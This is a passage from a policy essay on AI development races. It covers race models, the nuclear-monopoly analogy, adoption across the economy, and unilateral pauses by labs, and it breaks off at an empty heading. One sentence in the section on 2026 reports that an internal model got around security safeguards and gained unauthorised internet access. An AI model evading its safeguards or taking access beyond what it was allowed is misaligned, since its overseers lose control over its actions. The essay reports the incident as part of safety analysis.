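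In their first model, a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the research it has already done. A company working alone would expect a profit, but two companies racing to the end would both expect losses. A company that starts second should then drop out at once, even if it is only a day behind and has almost as good a chance of winning. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and have to quit, so it does better to quit before spending anything.

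The follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader. In one model, the research has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first stage can become the favourite to win. In another, companies see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can speed up and catch up before the leader reacts.

An example with invented numbers shows how the delay matters. The patent is worth 100. In each period a company can do nothing, take one step for a cost of 10, or take two steps for 30. If both companies finish in the same period, the one that has done more research gets the patent, and if they are equal each has a 50% chance. The table gives the model's equilibrium for these numbers.

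| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Expected profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Two steps | Two steps | 20 each |
| 1 and 2 | One step (60%) or two (40%) | Quit (60%) or two steps (40%) | 70 and 0 |
| 1 and 3 | One step | Quit | 90 and 0 |

Companies spend the most when they are level, although only one can win. A company one step behind still has a 12% chance of winning, because it sometimes speeds up while the leader is saving money. A company two steps behind gives up. As the delay gets shorter, a smaller gap makes the follower quit.

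Labs keep their best models private, so a lagging lab cannot be sure how far behind it is. In this model, that uncertainty keeps it in the race. Publishing accurate information about capabilities might persuade it to stop, but might also make it take more risks. In *Racing to the precipice*, where teams compete by cutting safety rather than by spending more, knowing who is ahead usually made a disaster more likely.

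The prediction that followers quit also assumes there is too little profit to support two competitors. In a gradual takeoff, several labs could probably keep selling their systems for years, so a lab in second place would not have that reason to stop. A fast takeoff that gave everything to one winner would be closer to a patent race, and private investors might well stop funding a lab that was clearly behind. But a government that feared military defeat would be much less likely to give up just because continuing was expensive.

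### The American nuclear monopoly

The American lead in atomic weapons also failed to produce lasting dominance. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in supplies and did not use the bomb.

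The United States did not come to dominate its rivals during its four-year lead in atomic weapons, partly because it had few bombs. Its stockpile was about a dozen in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, because plutonium and enriched uranium took a long time to make. American leaders also had little wish to start another world war. The case shows that a country can have a long lead in a decisive weapon without dominating its rivals, although a more ruthless government, or one with a larger stockpile, might have done so.

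The analogy with AI is weak because a lead in AI could be more powerful than the American nuclear monopoly was. The American lead did not grow by itself, since an atomic bomb could not help to design a better bomb or build a factory. A leading AI system might help to design a better AI system and build factories, which would extend its owner's lead. Bombs were also useful mainly for threatening destruction, which made them a poor tool for governing other countries. An advanced AI system might find ways to disable an opponent's weapons, or make its owner rich enough to dominate without a war.

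But a lead in AI could also be easier to lose. Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A rival that stole a trained AI model could run it immediately on chips it already owned.

The nuclear case is therefore most useful as a warning against equating a lead in time with power. A lab or country four years ahead would still need to produce enough of something useful in that time and be willing to use it. In a fast takeoff, the leader might have only weeks to do so.

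### Leadership in AI markets

By Golder and Tellis's definition, OpenAI has a good claim to be the pioneer in general-purpose language models. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, but Google did not release a competing chatbot until 2023.

Being first has not kept OpenAI's models ahead. Google briefly overtook them in 2025, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had joined them at the top by mid-2026. Suarez and Lanzolla's theory predicts this for a fast-changing technology. It also fits Lieberman's advice in UCLA Anderson Review that very large companies should usually let others open a market and then follow quickly. Google had the money, chips and researchers to do that.

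Commercial leads have lasted longer than technical leads, at least among consumers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, though rivals had offered comparable models for some time. Many people probably keep using the product they know as long as it is good enough. Saved conversations and personal settings also make switching less convenient.

Followers have still been able to build large businesses, whereas winner-take-all race models assume that second place is worth little. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. It did not need to take all of that from OpenAI, because the market was expanding quickly.

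Business customers can often switch more easily than consumers. A company that uses models through a standard software interface may be able to try another lab's model by changing a few lines of code, and it can use several labs' models at once. Switching becomes harder once the company has tested a model thoroughly, trained staff to use it and connected it to internal systems. A lab that is first to a new capability might therefore win customers and keep some of them after rivals catch up. This is a reason to release a product early, but it is a much smaller benefit than a decisive strategic advantage.

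Most of this commercial record comes from years when AI did little of the labs' research, so it is better evidence about the period before takeoff than about takeoff itself. If AI self-improvement began to protect the leader's position, one early sign would be a single lab staying ahead through several generations of models, as Samsung did in memory chips.

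## Does slow adoption in the economy weaken the case for racing?

A research lead brings economic power only when people use the technology. If adoption is slow, a country that invents something a few months early gains little, because its rivals will have the invention before most firms in any country have learned to use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A gets a new AI system six months before country B, and that adoption in each country then rises at a steady pace until every firm uses the system. If this takes 20 years in both countries, A's share of adopting firms is never more than 2.5 percentage points above B's. If it takes one year, the gap reaches 50 points. If it takes 20 years in A but only 15 in B, B overtakes A two years after A gets the system, when 10% of firms in each country use it. Slow adoption also gives people time to discover a system's faults before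 much depends on it.

### How long earlier technologies took

The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly two more decades for them to supply half. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove all the machines. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, new jobs and a lot of trial and error.

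Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. AI should reach most countries much sooner, because anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day of its release. But American factory owners could buy electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories, so access was not their main obstacle.

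The benefits can also take years to appear in official statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology requires investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as retraining staff and redesigning how they work. Suppose a firm takes ten of its 100 workers off production for a year to reorganise its work around AI. Its measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm is investing in future output. When the reorganisation later raises output, the statistics show the gain but not the investment behind it, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. After correcting for uncounted investment related to computers and software, the three economists estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

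Weak productivity figures in AI's early years are therefore poor evidence that its eventual effect will be small.

### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the history of diffusion to explain competition between states. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries at once, than on dominating the newest industries and taking the profits of being first, which is a common explanation.

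In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemical inventions, but the United States spread new machine tools and methods of mass production through more of its industry and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American firms using computers across more of the economy. He gives much of the credit to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

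If Ding is right, a government that wants economic power should worry less about whether its labs are three months ahead and more about whether its firms can use what the labs produce. His evidence comes from only a few industrial revolutions, and the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful resources, which may help explain its success. The contests he studied lasted decades, and rivals could get the important inventions fairly early. A takeoff of one to three years would leave little time to train engineers, and a leader might keep its best systems to itself. His theory is therefore a better argument against racing for ordinary economic gains than against racing to go through takeoff first.

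### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread like earlier technologies. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Their emphasis on diffusion follows Ding's book, as dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

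AI methods, such as language models, can improve very quickly without similar progress in applications, the products people build with them, or in adoption, the use of those products. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it could practise law. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to collect data on real roads and could not safely expand their tests all at once. In many organisations, important knowledge is not written down, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each one.

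Real use can also reveal faults that testing missed. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had already recognised the disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about a race to deploy unsafe applications than about a race to develop AI methods, but they think regulators can handle the deployment race one industry at a time. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Caution seems to have helped Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety and outlasted two less careful self-driving car competitors. Cruise lost its licence and later closed, and Uber sold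 its self-driving unit.

This supports race models in which a careless developer loses income during the race. But that happens only if customers and regulators can see the harm. A crash is easy to blame on a car, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies faced less pressure because it was hard to trace harms to their algorithms. Failures during a lab's internal research could be even harder to trace, because outsiders never see that work.

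Their analysis also explicitly leaves out military AI, but many advocates of racing care most about military power. Armed forces have to buy new systems, test them and train people to use them, so slow adoption probably limits many military uses too. Slow adoption limits cyberattacks much less, because a small team can carry one out without changing how an army works.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Non-proliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. For example, governments could pay for security testing of hospitals and power grids, or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

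There are two main arguments against trying to keep AI scarce. The first is that many organisations already know how to train capable models and falling costs let more of them do it, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. The second is that a society that relied on scarcity would have little protection once someone stole or leaked a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) adds that hostile states can match frontier capabilities within months. If so, racing also gains a country only a few months.

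But defences have to spread through the same slow organisations. The 2026 essay acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Anthropic says that fixing flaws quickly enough has become harder than finding them. Schools, hospitals and small government offices have few people to do this work. A lead of a few months could therefore be valuable if the leader used it to help defenders before anyone released a similar model.

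Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and open models to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they also accept that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise doing it cautiously and being ready to change course, which depends on recognising in time if their forecast is wrong.

### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). This was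 slightly faster than businesses had planned, since between December and May 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

If the share of US businesses using AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points per year, it will reach half by late 2029. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach half by mid-2028. Both dates are later than the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

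Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they measure something different. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000, and small firms use AI least. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census data by firm size, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms with surveys of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

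| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees, average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US firms weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
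| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Individuals' use of AI at work has grown more slowly than the models have improved. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows it rising from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, while use outside work rose from 36% to 50%.

Many of these users do very little with AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, notes that according to OpenAI, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of paying users used its more capable models on a given day.

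AI's measured effects on productivity and jobs are still small. Based on August 2024 figures for working hours, AI had raised US labour productivity by between 0.1% and 0.9%. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expect it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three, which is less than half a percentage point a year. Under Christiano's test, a gradual takeoff requires output to grow by about 19% a year.

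Census data on jobs are similar. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2% said it had reduced it. Young workers may be an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This gap can exist without widespread job losses because a firm that hires fewer beginners in one occupation may hire more people in another.

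About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive, whereas trying a chatbot costs nothing, and that people may have used their computers for more hours. They think AI adoption could be slower than PC adoption on a fair measure.

AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did, even when measured by how much people use it. AI use reached 0.5–3.5% of working hours in less than two years, while electric motors still supplied under 5% of factory power 17 years after Edison's power station opened. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI could spread as far in about a decade as electricity did in four decades. That would be exceptionally fast for a general-purpose technology, but it would still take several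 times longer than takeoff is likely to last.

### Do the fastest users set the pace?

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters. Hospitals were slow to buy tools like Epic's, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Like those from the other surveys, these figures overstate the depth of adoption because someone who asks an occasional question counts as a user.

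The stronger part of the reply is that the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI labs, governments and armed forces. Labs face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use new models before releasing them. Their research could therefore produce superintelligence even if other fields, such as accounting, adopt AI slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally said their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expected benefits and harms to come mainly from deployment. They have since given more weight to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and three members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything as well as top humans,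 but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the result would not be normal if such systems arrived within a decade, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

They still disagreed about whether a lab could build strong AGI on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would require a long period of feedback from real use, which would limit the pace. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if labs achieved recursive self-improvement.

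By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still didn't expect any single achievement in a lab to put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he argued that AI could do every task anyone can clearly specify and still leave people with the work in between, such as deciding what the tasks should be. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release updates moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their products have improved for users.

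Narayanan wants to keep that human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. He thinks people could lose that control in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without them, and that regulators should target such loops. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure both diffusion and progress towards recursive self-improvement. In its founders' first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

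The two camps agree more about the economy than about takeoff. The writer Derek Thompson praises the normal-technology essay and accepts its account of slow effects on jobs, but asks what follows if it is wrong about superintelligence. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that this is the wrong question. Both objections show why slow adoption alone can't settle whether a lab should race, though neither gives a reason to expect rapid adoption across the economy.

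### Fast research in a slow economy

Anthropic adopted its own AI much faster than American factories adopted electric power. Claude's share of the company's new code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. The factories took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% electric power.

Research at AI labs could accelerate dramatically while business surveys and national output figures barely changed. If, to use invented numbers, the leading labs employed 10,000 researchers and AI made each of them ten times as productive, the effect would be like adding 90,000 workers, or less than 0.06% of a workforce of 160 million.

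Slow adoption can also delay the smaller failures that are supposed to warn people in a gradual takeoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary organisations wait two years before giving a new kind of AI system serious responsibilities, and takeoff lasts 18 months. When takeoff ends, they will still be relying on the kinds of systems that existed before it began, so their experience will reveal little about the more dangerous systems that came later. Some warnings would arrive sooner, because programmers and hackers try new models immediately. But a lab could keep its most capable models private, and then even programmers and hackers outside the lab couldn't use them.

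Slow adoption could still restrain takeoff indirectly, because labs need enormous amounts of computing power and may be unable to buy it if customers will not pay for better models. But investors can pay for it long before customers do. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing in November 2026, when only about a quarter of US businesses used any AI. A few years of disappointing sales might make investors less willing to fund labs, but probably not soon enough to affect a one- or two-year takeoff that had already begun.

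The lab that finishes first may also need other people to adopt its inventions before it can dominate anyone. It would have to get factories to build its robots, or an army to use its weapons, and either could take long enough for rivals to catch up. This weakens the case for racing even in a fairly fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to help remove these obstacles, for instance by influencing the bureaucracies that enforce regulations. A very capable system might also do much of the reorganising that took factory owners decades, so adoption could be slow for years and then speed up abruptly. Physical construction would still take time, but some sources of power, such as the ability to disable an opponent's computer networks, require little construction.

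If research accelerates mainly inside labs, the most useful evidence will be in the labs' own records of how much work AI does and how quickly models improve. Labs have commercial reasons to hide these records. As Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration because it might help competitors. A government that relied on public adoption figures could therefore conclude that it had years to prepare when the leading labs already had reason to think otherwise.

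## When does a lab gain safety by pausing alone?

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can stop capability work, spend the time making its systems safer, and start again before anyone overtakes it. But its lead shrinks during the pause. Once the lead is gone, a rival has the most capable systems, and the lab's safety work protects people only from the lab's own systems unless other labs copy it.

Debates about pausing often confuse a unilateral pause with a joint one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter proposes that China and the United States both slow the training of new models, and the opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead. That is a serious objection only to a unilateral pause.

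Critics disagree with Anthropic about whether it plans to use its lead in this way. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then "burn its lead" on alignment research before finishing the takeoff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies adopt them.

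In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

### Spending a three-month lead

Suppose a lab has a three-month lead, takeoff is a year away, and a month of safety work on models close to takeoff is worth three months of work on today's models. These numbers are invented. The table gives safety work in equivalent months of work on today's models.

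| Pause now | Pause just before takeoff | Safety work gained | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 3 months | None |
| 1 month | 2 months | 7 months | None |
| None | 2 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| None | 3 months | 9 months | None |

If the lab needs six months' worth of extra safety work, it can wait to use its lead, get all of it, and still enter takeoff a month ahead of its rival. If it uses the whole lead now, it gets only half the work it needs and has no lead left when the more dangerous models arrive.

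Safety work may be more useful if done later, because researchers can study more capable models and get help from them. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose, points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly wrote theory and ran toy experiments. Davidson guessed that a pause might plausibly be ten times as useful once AI could help a lot with the problems the pause was meant to solve, and said he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. At that rate, the three-month lead in the example would be as useful as 30 months of work today.

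Nobody has measured how much a month of safety work now is worth compared with a month later, when models are more capable, and the answer can't be the same for every kind of work. A lab that wants to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service may have to replace hardware and rebuild its networks, which takes months however capable its models are. It should start that work early, but it can often do so without pausing, by hiring more people or moving them from other projects.

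A saved lead can also disappear before the lab uses it. In the example, an early pause gains three months' worth of work for certain, while a late one gains nine months' worth if the lab still has its lead and stops in time. Waiting is therefore better if the lab thinks the chance of both is above one in three. The chance may be lower than that for a lab only a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival. CA23 argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for a pause. Even if each month of a late pause is worth three months of work today, a perfectly timed pause would then gain less than three months' worth.

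### Why a fast takeoff makes the moment easy to miss

A late pause works only if the lab recognises that it is late. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, lists three things that developers of advanced AI need: progress on safety, the ability to judge how much risk a new capability brings, and the ability to hold capability back when safety requires it. A lab that uses its lead to pause is holding capability back to make progress on safety, and it needs to be able to judge risk to know when to do so.

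A lab needs time to judge whether a model is too risky to continue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab needs six weeks to test a worrying model, argue about the results and stop. Six weeks is about 6% of a two-year takeoff but more than two thirds of a two-month one, so in the faster takeoff the lab would have replaced the model before it finished deciding what to do about it.

Something like this may have happened in 2026, when progress was still much slower than that. METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that the company may have passed its early-warning threshold for automated research without noticing, though this did no obvious harm.

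If the lab does notice in time, a fast takeoff makes it easier to pause without losing the lead. A lab three months ahead in a one-month takeoff could stop halfway for almost two months and still finish before its rival began. In a two-year takeoff, the same pause would leave it one month ahead, with most of the dangerous period still to come. But a lab halfway through a one-month takeoff would be two weeks from a decisive advantage over its rivals, and its staff might find it very hard to stop.

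A gradual takeoff gives a lab more chances to pause, and each mistake does less harm. The lab can pause briefly, see what it learns, and pause again with a better model. But if it leads by only three months, its pauses will soon use up that lead in a takeoff that lasts years. After that, it can pause again only by falling behind or by persuading others to stop too.

### How much the rival's safety matters

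A pause makes the lab's own system safer, but it also makes it more likely that someone else's system comes first. Whether the pause makes the world safer depends on both effects.

Suppose a lab that does not pause has a 70% chance of finishing first. The risk of disaster is 20% if it finishes first and 30% if its rival does, so the total risk is 23%. A pause would halve the lab's own risk to 10%. If the pause also lowered the lab's chance of finishing first to 50%, the total risk would fall to 20%. If that chance dropped to 30%, the total risk would rise to 24%. With these invented numbers, pausing reduces the total risk as long as the lab keeps more than a 35% chance of finishing first.

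If the rival's risk were also 20%, pausing could never increase the total risk, however much of its lead the lab lost. A lead is worth protecting for safety's sake only to the extent that the lab is safer than whoever would replace it. People disagree most about whether the lab is safer. Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the plan to get ahead and then use the lead for safety starts from the belief that "we are the good guys". He thinks the plan is therefore the same in practice as openly trying to dominate.

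Some labs are plainly more careful than others, and Buterin's objection doesn't show otherwise. But every lab has a motive to think itself the careful one, and its staff know far more about their own precautions than about other labs' precautions. A lab should therefore discount its estimate of how much safer it is. In the example, if the lab believes its rival's risk is 30% but the true figure is 22%, pausing is safer as long as the lab keeps about a 12% chance of winning, rather than the 35% it would calculate from its own estimate.

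### Does pausing make takeoff faster later?

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a different argument against pausing. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He gave two main reasons. If labs held back, unused chips would pile up and create an overhang. Coordination would also be easier early, while there were only a few frontier labs, most of them Western and at least somewhat worried about the risks.

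On this view, moving quickly now uses up the spare chips and makes later progress smoother, so people get less time before takeoff but more time during it.

One reply is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A lab can make takeoff start sooner by spending more, but how long takeoff lasts depends mostly on the technology. If software can improve itself explosively, using up the spare chips in advance will shorten the time before takeoff without preventing a fast one.

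**The backfire model**, a simple model from the same 2023 debate, makes the overhang objection more precise and also challenges OpenAI's argument. It treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If a pause slows software progress, the world reaches that level later, with more spending and better chips but worse software. That leaves more software improvements still to be made when takeoff begins. Automated researchers can make those improvements faster than anyone can build factories, so takeoff is faster.

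Spending more on training has the same effect, because it also lets the world reach the starting level with worse software. It also gives the lab a larger automated workforce at the start of takeoff. A lab that spends 100 times as much on a training run typically trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and the chips it used can then run ten times as many copies of the finished model. When the modeller made spending rise three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. These speeds are illustrative, since several of the takeoff model's inputs are arbitrary, but the increase suggests that a lab that races by building ever larger training runs may make takeoff faster in the same way as a lab that pauses its software research.

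The model may underestimate the benefit of spending early because it treats the stock of unused money and chips as fixed. In reality, chip production keeps growing, so a lab that delays spending leaves a larger stock to use later.

A comment under *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that catching up through an overhang usually cancels only part of the delay from a pause.

Suppose a lab stops its work on algorithms for six months while its available computing power keeps growing, and it can use all of that power as soon as it resumes. If better algorithms and more computing power each normally account for half of all progress, the pause delays the lab by three months. The table compares this with a case where algorithms account for 80% of progress. Both the 50% and 80% figures are invented.

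| Share of progress from algorithms | Delay if only algorithm research stops | Delay if only growth in computing power stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If he is right, the 2023 worry about chips piling up during a pause is weaker, because chips account for a smaller part of progress. A pause that also halts algorithm research should then lose less of its effect when the lab catches up afterward.

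The same fact makes stopping large training runs much less useful if research continues. New methods would accumulate instead of chips, and the lab could apply them all in its next run. This overhang has limits, because some methods can only be shown to work in large runs and because experiments need chips. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

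Overhang is a much stronger objection to long pauses than to the few months a lab could pause by using up its lead. If a lab's stock of chips doubles every year, it will have 19% more chips after a three-month pause and four times as many after a two-year pause.

The objection that a pause creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that allows a sudden jump in capabilities when work resumes, applies mainly to joint pauses. When one lab stops alone, its rivals keep using the new chips and methods, so the frontier doesn't jump when the lab returns. The lab itself might jump, though, if it goes straight from an old model to a much stronger one and skips the versions in between that its safety researchers could have studied. If the overhang is large, the lab can catch up quickly and loses little of its lead, but its pause delays dangerous systems very little.

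### What labs have promised

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei said that year that such policies were meant as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

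Anthropic gave more weight to competitors in later versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop alone and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other developers from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

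The 2026 condition makes some sense, since a lab loses least by pausing when it is ahead. But it also leaves the lab's leaders to decide whether they are ahead, and a few weeks' lead over another US lab might not count as being ahead. In June, Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and could prove it.

The other two large US labs also took their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the safety measures might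 depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These clauses follow the logic of race models, in which a precaution that slows a lab down does less good if a careless rival will finish first anyway. The weakness of the clauses is that one careless lab can give all the others a reason to relax, and each lab that relaxes makes the excuse more convincing for the rest. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk better than Google DeepMind's, because a lab that has to announce publicly that it is weakening its safeguards will probably be more reluctant to do so.

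OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise that works in the opposite way. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A lab that was behind and kept such a promise would give the leader more time for safety work than its lead alone would. The promise is hard to enforce, because the lab that is behind decides whether the leader is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI.

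### What labs did in 2026

OpenAI acted before Anthropic. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Pauses that respond to a specific failure like this one are the easiest to justify to investors and staff.

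On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing 11 days before the announcement, so it could easily afford to wait.

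The company planned to use the time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects. If 100 people stayed in their new roles for only the six weeks of the delay, they would do about 12 person-years of work. They could do much more if they stayed longer, and their work may matter more than the delay itself.

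Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research and continue capability research with older models. Amodei described this as a small first step and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

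### How much time these steps buy

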